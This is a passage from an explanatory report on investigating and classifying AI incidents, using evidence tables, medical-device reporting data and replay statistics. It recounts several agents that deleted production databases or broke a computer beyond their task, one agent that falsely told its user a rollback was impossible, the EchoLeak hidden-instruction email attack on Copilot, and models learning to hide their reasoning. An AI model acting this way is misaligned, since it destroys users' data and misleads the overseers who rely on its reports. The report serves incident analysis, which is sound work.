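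An organisation can also set a lower threshold for recording incidents than the law sets for reporting them. Staff can log every event that caused harm, or would have if someone had not caught it, before anyone decides on the cause. The log will then contain all three classes of incident, and the organisation can decide which entries it has to report.

### The evidence that separates the classes

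Each item below provides information that the others mostly cannot. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user types anything.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What did the person ask for, and what came back? | A wrong answer to a clear request suggests a system failure |
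| Tool logs | What did the system do, and in what order? | An action that nobody requested suggests a system failure |
| Model version | Which system acted that day, and does the fault recur in it? | A fault that began with an update suggests a system failure |
| System prompt | Was the system following someone else's instructions? | The developer or deployer may have caused the behavior |
| Permissions | What could the system reach, and who allowed it? | The deployer may have given it too much access |
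| What the screen showed | What could the person know at the time? | Missing or misleading information suggests an interaction failure |
| The user's training and goal | Did the person know the rules, and what did they want? | A slip suggests use error, a deliberate breach misuse |
| Chances to intervene | Could the person have stopped or undone the action in time? | No real chance suggests an interaction failure |

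In the bakery case, the prompts, outputs and tool logs for the midnight payment all look normal. An investigator with only those records would probably blame the supplier or the clerk. A screenshot of the payment list would show that the clerk could not see the amounts, and the list of available buttons would show that the clerk had no way to hold a payment.

The items often support different classifications. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to another computer on the local network, then walked away and forgot about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. The prompt asked only for a connection, so the extra changes suggest a system failure. But letting the agent keep running commands with nobody watching was a decision about permissions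 and oversight. An investigator who had only the prompt and the damage would miss that second factor.

Several parties hold the evidence. The developer usually has the model version and the outputs, while the deployer knows the permissions and the training it gave its staff. The only record of what the user saw and wanted may be their memory, so an investigator should interview them early, before they read other accounts of the incident.

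Fixing a system can destroy evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering an AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider can still patch a dangerous system once it has notified them. The European Commission's draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of changes to consider. Anyone not covered by these rules can also preserve evidence by saving the logs, the settings and a picture of the interface before changing anything.

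### Ezell's framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to collecting evidence about incidents involving AI agents. They adapted methods from aviation and other industries that trace accidents through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. Their version has three kinds of factor.

| Factor | What it covers | Records that help test it |
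|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System documentation, change logs, system prompts, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | User prompts, web pages and other inputs, details of each tool |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions |

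System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single fault can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors depend on the situation, so a customer service agent might usually look up a person's order history but give generic advice when the database limits the number of requests.

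Cognitive errors are closest to the harm and arise from the other two. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. The agent could overlook existing code (observation), fail to realize that subscribers need recurring billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). The term describes visible flaws in an agent's behavior and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

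The framework connects these factors to two sets of records. Incident reports should include the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, basic facts about each tool, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers should keep the fuller records and share them with investigators on request:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and the other components, with timestamps
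- a log of changes to training data, learning methods and scaffolding for each new version
- what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, and what errors came back
- the state of the tool before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart

For a serious incident, investigators may also need secure access to the same model version so that they can rerun the event.

These factors do not translate directly into the classes used here. If an agent misunderstands a request, Ezell and colleagues would record a cognitive error, but the cause could be a poor model or an instruction that no competent assistant could have followed, so the coder still has to read the prompt and decide. A larger gap is that the framework applies methods for studying human error to the agent and has no factor for what the user knew, what the screen showed or whether anyone could have intervened.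 Logs of the agent's messages to the user cover part of this. For interaction failures, an investigator should add the last three items from the evidence table.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much can remain unknown without internal records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The first problem might require a clearer separation between emails and instructions, while the second might require different training. The class is fairly clear because the user did nothing, even though the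 detailed cause is unknown.

The model's written reasoning could help settle such questions, but it is not conclusive. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can also teach a model to hide it. An investigator should check the reasoning against the tool logs, as they would check a witness's statement against other evidence.

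### Evidence and privacy

The most useful records also contain the most private information. A full log of an agent's work can include its user's emails, purchases, location and passwords. Recording what was on the screen and what the user was trying to do also means monitoring people at work.

Developers limit this risk partly by deleting data. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements that it would store nothing by default. A bakery that discovered a wrong payment in its quarterly accounts could find that the log had already been deleted.

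A policy like this could also bias the classification. Evidence of detected misuse can survive for two years, while evidence of an ordinary slip or a confusing screen disappears after a month unless someone notices the problem in time. Investigators could then confirm misuse more often than the other classes, even if it were no more common.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. Developers would also keep logs longer where the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. Reports would contain redacted logs, and only authorised investigators would see the rest. This protects users better than publishing everything, but the public has to trust an investigation that few people can check.

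### What medical device reports contain

A legal duty to report does not guarantee usable evidence. Babic and colleagues studied the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events involving medical devices. They identified devices on the FDA's list of AI devices that the agency had authorised from 2010 to 2023 and searched for linked reports from the same period, which gave them 823 devices and 943 reports. They counted missing entries in four fields and read individual reports to check whether the text matched the codes.

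| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because Babic and colleagues also report 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which add up to 610 of 943, or 65%. That is still far above the figure for devices overall.

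Anyone classifying the cause needs these four fields. A home user and a laboratory technician have different training, so the same wrong reading may suggest a different explanation for each. The date helps identify the software version. But even a report with all four filled in would not show what was on the screen.

Manufacturers could not always get the missing information from users. In one report on a blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company's staff. In another, the company tried several times to contact the user and got no reply.

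The codes that are present can mislead. Of the 943 reports, 857 (91%) have the event type "malfunction", 84 "injury" and two "death". Both deaths involved users of the DarioHealth monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. In one, the family said the death was unrelated. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested the monitor was involved.

Many of the reports coded as malfunctions did not describe malfunctions either. In two of them, one DarioHealth user got a wrong result from an expired cartridge of test strips, and another "realized that it was his own mistake". Babic and colleagues write that many reports coded as malfunctions of the algorithm were errors by technicians or analysts, but they do not give a number. The 91% therefore cannot be used as a rate of system failure, and the study does not show how much to reduce it.

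A report on HeartFlow, software that analyses heart scans, is harder to judge. A patient received a negative result and later developed serious chest pain. A new scan showed that the first result was wrong, and the patient needed urgent treatment. The report has the code "injury". The company traced the error to an analyst, not the software, so Babic and colleagues consider the code inaccurate. But the patient was injured, and US rules count user error, so the code seems defensible as a record of the outcome. However, readers take an outcome code as evidence about the cause. If the analyst worked for HeartFlow, the hospital received a faulty result from the product it had bought, and system failure would be a better label than use error.

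The reports also come from very few products. A system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of them and the DarioHealth glucose monitor for 275, together 63%. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four largest product types account for 776 reports, or 82%, although their text says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, against about 85% for other devices. Reports on AI devices are clearly concentrated, but perhaps no more so than reports on other devices. Overall percentages therefore mostly describe these two products. They do not show that the products are unsafe, since nobody knows how often people use them, and their makers may report more diligently than others.

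Babic and colleagues argue that some problems, such as badly calibrated probabilities, cannot appear in reports on single patients. For deaths and serious injuries, they would like an independent investigation before anyone files a report. That would probably make the codes more accurate, but it would also delay the warning, a problem Arnold and Llerena raise about SB 53. Two-stage reports, which the medical device codes already allow, would avoid both the delay and the less accurate codes.

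### When the cause cannot be determined

A coder should be free to give "cannot be determined" (the "cause not established" value from the previous section) as a final answer. Suppose a DarioHealth user reports a wrong reading and then stops answering the phone. The report could reflect a system failure (the sensor failed), a use error (the strips had expired) or an interaction failure (the app displayed the result in a way that was easy to misread).

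Coders may use this value to avoid difficult decisions, and companies may benefit from withholding evidence. A scheme can reduce both risks by requiring the coder to record which classes remain possible, which piece of evidence would decide between them, and who has it. An entry such as "System failure or interaction failure; the vendor has not released the screen records" is useful and shows who is responsible for the missing evidence. As in the device codes, the coder should also keep this value separate from "not yet investigated".

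Undetermined cases have to stay in the totals. Suppose coders give each of 100 incidents one label and find 30 system failures, 20 use errors and 10 interaction failures, but cannot determine the other 40. If they drop the 40, system failures make up 50% of the rest and interaction failures about 17%. But if the missing evidence turned up, the share of system failures could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the share of interaction failures anywhere from 10% to 50%. The 50% and 17% figures are right only if the undetermined cases resemble the others. They probably do not, because organisations record evidence of what a person could see or stop least often, so interaction failures are more likely than system failures to be left undetermined.

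## Testing for system failure

An investigator who suspects a system failure has to show that the product fell short of some standard, and that the fault lay in the product and not in what someone fed it or asked of it. The test has four steps:

1. State what the system was supposed to do.
2. Establish what it did, from logs and other records.
3. Rule out bad input, and check the software around the model.
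4. Try to reproduce the behavior under the same conditions.

In the case of the bakery's misread invoice, the assistant was supposed to pay the amount shown, but the bank record shows that it paid $9,000 instead of $900. The stored image is sharp and shows $900, so neither the supplier nor the clerk supplied a wrong figure. If the assistant reads the same image as $9,000 again, the case for a system failure is very strong. If it reads the image correctly this time, there is still a case for a system failure, because the records already show what happened that night. Reproducing the error mainly helps to find the faulty part and estimate how often it fails.

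The law requires medical device makers to do some of this. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) treats anything a manufacturer could learn by testing the device as information it reasonably knows. The exemption for user errors without serious harm applies only if the manufacturer finds "no other performance issue". The current federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 820.35 Control of records*, also requires manufacturers to record how they investigated any complaint about a possible failure to meet specifications. They can skip the investigation if they have already investigated a similar complaint. Skipping it is riskier for AI, since two similar complaints a month apart may concern different versions of the model.

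### Choosing the standard

For a medical device, the standard is mostly written down. Under the *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* from UTMB, a Texas medical school, the performance specifications include every claim in the labelling. Under the eCFR, a product's intended use depends on the objective intent of the people responsible for its labelling, and their advertising can be evidence of that intent. A manufacturer therefore can't easily write a narrow specification and advertise something broader.

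A general-purpose model has no comparable specification, because people use it for tasks as different as writing poems and running payroll. An investigator therefore has to choose a substitute. Some developers publish a behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how a model should handle instructions and conflicts between them. Many also publish a system card, which describes a model's test results and known weaknesses. The investigator could also use statements of intended use, marketing claims or what an ordinary person would expect.

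The choice can decide the verdict. Suppose the bakery's flour supplier writes its invoices by hand, and the assistant reads a handwritten $900 as $9,000:

| Standard | What it might contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | The assistant is for printed invoices | Not a system failure, because the bakery used it outside its purpose |
| Behavior specification | The model should ask before acting on an uncertain reading | System failure, if the reading was uncertain |
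| System card | The model misreads one handwritten amount in 200 | Undecided, because a single error fits the stated rate |
| Marketing claim | The assistant pays every bill correctly | System failure |
| Ordinary expectation | A competent bookkeeper would query a flour bill ten times the usual size | System failure |

Each of these has weaknesses. Behavior specifications usually describe aims without giving an acceptable error rate. System cards describe the model, but the bakery bought a product that someone else may have built on it. Marketing exaggerates, and ordinary expectations differ between people and rise as the technology improves. Intended-use statements are the easiest for a maker to exploit, because a narrow enough statement lets the maker call almost any failure improper use.

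A sensible approach is to start with the most specific statement the maker published before the incident, then check whether the marketing or ordinary expectations would lead to a different verdict. If so, the coder should record both verdicts and the standard behind each. A limit buried in the documentation should count for less if the maker promised the opposite on its sales page.

A real investigation shows how much can depend on this. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, and each fares differently under the possible standards:

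- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. The software did what its makers intended and a message explained the change, so by the specification nothing failed. Users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff".
- A second change should have cleared the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. This was a malfunction by Anthropic's own design.
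- A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short. The line also hurt coding quality, with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Judged by the instruction, the change worked, but judged by any claim about coding quality, it was a failure.

A coder who used only the maker's specification would find one clear system failure here, while one who used ordinary expectations could find three.

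### When one wrong output is not a malfunction

A single case can show that a system misread an invoice, but it can't show that a probability was wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This doesn't show that the device failed, because even if it works perfectly, one in five patients with that score will be healthy.

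A fault can show up in the results for a group of patients. In Babic and colleagues' example, the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of disease, but only 30 have it. The device appears to be miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if the probabilities were right and the patients independent, the expected number of ill patients would be 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, and 30 is 12.5 standard deviations below that.

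The group has to include everyone with that score, not just the people who complained. Suppose a well-calibrated device gives 1,000 patients a score of 80%. About 200 will be healthy, and some of them may report a false alarm, while the roughly 800 who are ill will have nothing to report. An investigator who reads only the complaints will think the device was always wrong. The hospital's records contain the other outcomes, but incident databases rarely do.

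Miscalibration can also develop after a device goes on sale. Babic and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the patient population changes, as when a device trained on obese younger men is used on older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Whether either is a system failure again depends on the standard. Poor performance in older men is a failure of the product if the maker sold the device for all adults. But if the maker limited it to younger men and a hospital used it for everyone, the hospital's decision is at least part of the cause.

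To detect some faults, Babic and colleagues suggest comparing similar patients, who should get similar results. In their example, a skin cancer tool relies too much on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, so it wrongly flags harmless moles more often in paler patients. Two people with medically equivalent moles but very different results would be enough to suggest that the tool may be at fault.

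The argument about probabilities applies only when the standard allows a certain rate of mistakes, as with a risk score or a tool that reads handwriting with known accuracy. But if the bakery's assistant has a firm rule never to pay more than $5,000 without approval, a single unapproved payment of $9,000 breaks it.

### Model, data or surrounding software

People often blame "the AI" or "the model" when the fault is somewhere else in the product. Most of the problems reported with machine-learning medical devices, for instance, concerned the data going in. The bakery's $900 could turn into $9,000 in at least four places:

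| Part | Possible fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data capture | The scanner adds a mark that looks like a zero | Compare the paper with the image the model received |
| Model | The model misreads a clear image | Give the model the same image outside the product |
| Surrounding software | The model returns "900.0" and the code drops the decimal point | Compare the model's raw output with the amount the code passed on |
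| Integration | The assistant sends the total for ten sacks, and the payment system treats it as the price of one | Compare what one system sends with what the next expects |

If the vendor supplied all of these parts, all four faults are system failures, but each needs a different repair. If the bakery attached its own scanner, the coder should record that as the deployer's decision. Bad input from a person, such as a clerk uploading the wrong invoice, is a use error, and the assistant may have processed that invoice correctly.

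The most useful check is to keep the input the same and remove one part of the system at a time. Anthropic could do this with Claude Code because customers can also use the same models directly through the API, an interface for programmers. The API was unaffected, so the fault was in the product around the model. Anthropic also found the harmful line in the system prompt by removing lines and measuring the effect of each.

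An unaltered model can give bad answers through the API. Users complained of such answers in August and September 2025, and InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in its infrastructure. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of some servers, and the third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

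The data inside a product can also be at fault. In Babic and colleagues' study, many of the reports on the microbe identification system seem to stem from limits in its library of known microbes. A better matching algorithm would not help much if the library lacked the right profile.

When a model reads something and acts on it, an investigator can test the two steps separately. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) does this for single decisions by asking a model controlled questions and varying the input, which requires no access to the model's internals. In the bakery, the investigator would first ask the assistant only for the amount on the invoice, then let it make a payment in a test account. If it correctly reads $900 but pays $9,000, the error occurs after the reading step.

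Outsiders can rarely run these tests and may only be able to identify "potential" causes. In Pittaras and McGregor's scheme, annotators link each tag to the passage in the news report that supports it and add a comment explaining their reasoning. A coder who later gets access to the logs can then see which inference to correct.

### How many replays are enough

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one normal replay shows very little. Suppose the assistant misreads a certain invoice in 2% of runs. An investigator who runs 50 replays has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of failing to reproduce the fault.

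To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the investigator needs enough replays, n, to make 0.98ⁿ no larger than 0.05. The solution is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3, so 149 replays. Rarer faults need many more:

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that 50 replays miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
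| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Investigators rarely know the fault rate in advance, but they can use the same calculation to interpret a clean result. If n replays show no fault, a rate above roughly 3/n is unlikely at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty clean replays therefore make a rate above about 6% unlikely, but a 2% rate is still quite possible. At 1,000 invoices a month, a 2% rate would mean about 20 wrong payments each month.

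This arithmetic holds only if the replays are independent and match the conditions of the incident. For an agent, each replay has to start from a fresh copy of the files, accounts and other tools as they were before the incident. Using a copy also protects the live system, where reproducing a deletion would delete real data.

The model's settings also affect whether a replay reproduces the fault. "Temperature" controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. An investigator who lowers the temperature to get tidy results may keep the fault from appearing, because the wrong reading might never be the most likely. A "seed" fixes the random numbers behind the choices, so 149 replays with the same seed could amount to one replay repeated 149 times. Unless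 the original seed is known, the investigator should keep the original temperature and vary the seed.

Even a known seed doesn't guarantee the same output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the calculations for every request in it, so the output can vary even at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several chips and models and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Close choices between tokens are therefore the hardest to reproduce. In the experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using four chips instead of two generally increased the variation, and more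 precise arithmetic mostly removed it.

Exact replay is possible, but it can slow the system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small model, but their first version reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. The provider would also need to have been running the system this way before the incident. For most incidents, investigators will have to estimate a failure rate from many replays.

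### When the model or the context has changed

The model may have changed by the time an investigation starts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" with each response to help customers notice such changes, but it helps only if someone saved it. Clean replays on a newer version are evidence only about that version. If the provider says the update fixed a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, the investigator needs about 149 clean replays to check that claim too.

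When a fault begins with an update, the timing suggests which version is responsible but not necessarily what caused the fault. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Testing the changes one by one could miss such a fault.

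Lost context can make a failure harder to reproduce than a changed model does. The Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Someone who copied the user's last prompt into a new session would never have triggered it, however many times they tried. The formula for replays applies only when the replays recreate the conditions for the fault.

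Anthropic struggled with this even though it had the code and the logs. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the reported problems, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from the public. Meanwhile a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's findings don't confirm every claim in that audit, but the symptoms it describes matched closely. Saved sessions can therefore reveal a fault that the maker's tests miss.

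If the context is gone, the investigator can still try plausible reconstructions, such as putting a long conversation or an idle period before the prompt. If a reconstruction produces the fault, the system could have failed in this way. If none does, the cause may have to stay undetermined.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

When people ask an agent why it did something, as they often do, the answer can read like a confession. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It added that it had guessed instead of checking and had not understood what it was doing, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *AI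 Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, also attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

The quoted confession leaves out several causes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token that covered the customer's entire account. The token's access was this broad partly because Railway's setup process did not make the narrower options obvious. Railway's API deleted the data immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway later recovered the data.

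An investigator should also check Railway's account of the incident, because the company has a reputation to protect. Most of that account concerns settings that someone can inspect, unlike the agent's claim to have guessed. Here too, whether the system failed depends on the standard applied. The API carried out an authorised request as designed, but it fell short of Railway's stated philosophy that every action can be undone.

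An agent's account can also be false. After the Replit agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions. The rollback worked, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

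*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. In the experiments in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the framing of a situation changed the model's description of its own state, while its functional state stayed the same. An angry user who asks "Why did you ignore my rules?" may therefore get a confession partly because the wording of the question prompts one.

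Reasoning written before an answer can be unreliable too. In one test in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change. The agent still reached almost the same final answer, so the stated reasoning had apparently not determined it. An explanation written after an incident is even weaker evidence, because the agent may no longer have its original reasoning. During the Claude Code bug, the model kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so any later account of them would have been a reconstruction.

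*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, finds that models' explanations do help predict their behavior. In its test, an observer sees a model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction. This finding is compatible with the doubts above, since explanations can be useful on average and still be wrong about a particular incident.

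An investigator can use the same idea to check an explanation. Suppose the bakery's assistant says it mistook a smudge for a zero. If that is true, removing the smudge from the image should remove the error. If the error occurs in 2% of replays, the investigator would need to replay the cleaned image about 149 times, and the original enough times to confirm that the error still occurs. If the assistant misreads the cleaned image just as often, the smudge was not the cause.

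## Testing for use error and misuse

If a malfunction alone does not explain an incident, the investigator has to examine what the user did. The main questions are whether the user knowingly departed from the intended use and whether the maker could reasonably have prevented it. Medical device practice has a decision tree for this. It works fairly well for AI products, although a chatbot has no manual that defines every correct use.

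### The medical device definitions

IEC first divides the use of a device into normal and abnormal use, then divides normal use into correct use and use error. With the 2020 amendment, the definitions are:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Normal use | Operation, routine inspection, adjustment and stand-by "according to the instructions for use", or according to accepted practice if the device comes without instructions |
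| Correct use | "Normal use without use error" |
| Use error | Something a user does, or fails to do, with the device that produces a result other than "that intended by the manufacturer or expected by the user" |
| Abnormal use | A deliberate and conscious breach of normal use, whether by acting or by failing to act, that is also "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk control" for the maker |

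According to the notes to these definitions, ignoring the instructions is a use error only if the device then responds differently from what the maker intended or the user expected. Failing to complete a task is also a use error, but an unexpected result caused by a malfunction is not.

IEC treats a deliberate act as a use error, not abnormal use, if a better interface could reasonably have prevented it. Consciously disregarding a safety warning counts as abnormal use, but the maker must first establish that the intended users can perceive the warning, understand it and use the device correctly with its help. The standard puts safe design first, then protective measures in the device, and only then warnings, other information and training. A warning not tested on users is therefore weak evidence that someone who ignored it was at fault.

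FDA's definitions are closer to the IEC's than they used to be. FDA's 2016 human factors guidance described abnormal use as an intentional act or omission that reflects "violative or reckless use or sabotage" and that interface design could not reasonably control. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). According to the human factors firm Research Collective, the new definition of abnormal use closely follows the IEC's, and the guidance now defines normal use too.

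The larger difference concerned use error. FDA's 2016 definition has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The user's action, or lack of action, differed from what the manufacturer expected.
- The result differed from what the user expected.
- Device failure was not the only cause.
- The result did or could cause harm.

Under the IEC's definition, a use error occurs when the result differs from what either the maker intended or the user expected, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a technician might dismiss a calibration reminder and the device carries on, as the technician expected. If the maker could have made calibration compulsory, this is a use error under the IEC's definition but not under FDA's 2016 wording, because the user expected the result. Two databases using these different definitions could therefore report different numbers of use errors from the same events.

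### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists divide errors further, according to what went wrong in the person's intention, memory or action. The bakery's clerk could make any of these:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The intention is right, but the action is not | The clerk means to type $900 and types $9,000 | Ask for confirmation of unusual amounts |
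| Lapse | The person forgets a step | The clerk plans to cancel a duplicate payment after lunch and forgets | Flag duplicates until someone deals with them |
| Mistake | The person carries out the plan correctly, but the plan is wrong | The clerk enters the price of ten sacks in a field meant for the price of one | Label the field clearly |

The IEC's current definitions do not use these terms. Its earlier standard classified errors in more detail, but the 2015 edition dropped that classification, partly because the boundaries were often unclear, according to the Johner Institute. The institute gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit. The log entry is the same whether this was a slip, because the user didn't look properly, or a mistake, because the user didn't know there were two units.

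For AI incidents, the type of error is a useful optional detail under "use error". A coder should fill it in only when there is evidence of what the person meant to do, and getting that evidence usually requires an interview.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, instead uses the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It can be deliberate or accidental, so it includes use errors as well as some abnormal use.

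According to the Johner Institute, a manufacturer should expect that a patient might share lancets, the small blades for drawing a drop of blood, with family members even though the instructions say to use each one once. It need not expect a surgeon to use a general-purpose disposable scalpel for experimental surgery on tiny nerves. Whether an act is reasonably foreseeable depends on its probability, but the institute's rule of thumb is that any act that has happened once qualifies.

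Foreseeability therefore belongs in a field of its own, next to the class of failure. Put together with the classes used here, the test runs as follows:

1. Does a malfunction alone explain the result? If so, the incident is a system failure.
2. Did the user's act or omission lead to a result that the maker did not intend or the user did not expect? If not, the use was correct and the cause lies elsewhere.
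3. Did the user knowingly depart from the provider's stated purpose or rules? If so, record misuse, and note separately any evidence of malice and whether interface design could have prevented the act.
4. If the user acted in good faith, did they have a fair chance to know, see, stop or undo what was happening? If so, record a use error. If not, the incident may be an interaction failure, especially if another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same.
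5. Whatever the class, could the maker have foreseen the act?

The third step differs from the IEC's approach, which would probably classify the clerk's borrowed login as a use error because a fingerprint check could have stopped it. A coder who records misuse and also notes that a design change would have prevented the act can convert the label to the IEC's "use error".

### What 266 device reports found

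In 2023, Australian researchers published the first systematic analysis of safety problems reported with machine-learning medical devices. The analysis predates medical products built on today's language models. The researchers searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021 involving 508 devices that earlier publications had listed as using AI. After checking that each device used machine learning, they had 266 reports on 25 devices.

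Two researchers coded each report independently and then agreed on a final answer, with a third to settle disagreements. They first decided whether the problem lay mainly with the device or its use, then assigned a single, more specific cause. For this they took the root cause that the reporter had identified, or the most significant factor that set off the event. Manufacturers had filed 241 of the 266 reports, so the coding often relied on the manufacturer's explanation.

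They found 248 device problems (93%) and 18 use problems (7%). By stage, the problems were:

| Where the problem arose | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data going into the device | 218 | 82% |
| The device itself, mostly errors by the algorithm | 28 | 11% |
| The device's output | 1 | under 1% |
| The user's input, settings or handling | 11 | 4% |
| Use contrary to the device's stated indications | 7 | 3% |

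These rows add up to 265, one short of the total. Of the 218 reports that make up the 82%, only 15 involved flawed data, such as scans with parts cut off. In the other 203, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical fault such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a machine that would not start. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Without that model, use problems would account for up to 18 of the remaining 82 reports, or 22%.

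Use problems were rarer than device problems but more often harmful. Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). The relative risk was 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7), though it would be lower if many harmless use errors never reached the database.

A single code can leave out factors that contributed to an event. In one case counted only as a use problem, a member of staff was planning a patient's radiotherapy from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen. They accidentally clicked on a function and moved the target area. A later review missed the error, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The click was a slip, but the small screen, a function that was easy to trigger by accident and the failed review also contributed.

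### The heart monitor that reported a normal rhythm

Five of the seven reports of use contrary to a device's indications describe people who used the same type of consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack. The monitor records an electrocardiogram and can detect several kinds of irregular heartbeat. All five people got a reading of "normal sinus rhythm". One, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed going to hospital because the device "said nothing was wrong". Two others did not delay, a fourth may have, and it is unknown whether the fifth did.

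The manufacturer attributed these events to use error. It noted that the device is labelled as not intended to detect heart attacks, and that a heart can keep a normal rhythm during one.

The first step of the test supports the manufacturer, because the device met its specification if the rhythm really was normal. But an ordinary buyer might expect a heart monitor to detect a heart attack, and a coder who judged the device by that standard could call this a system failure.

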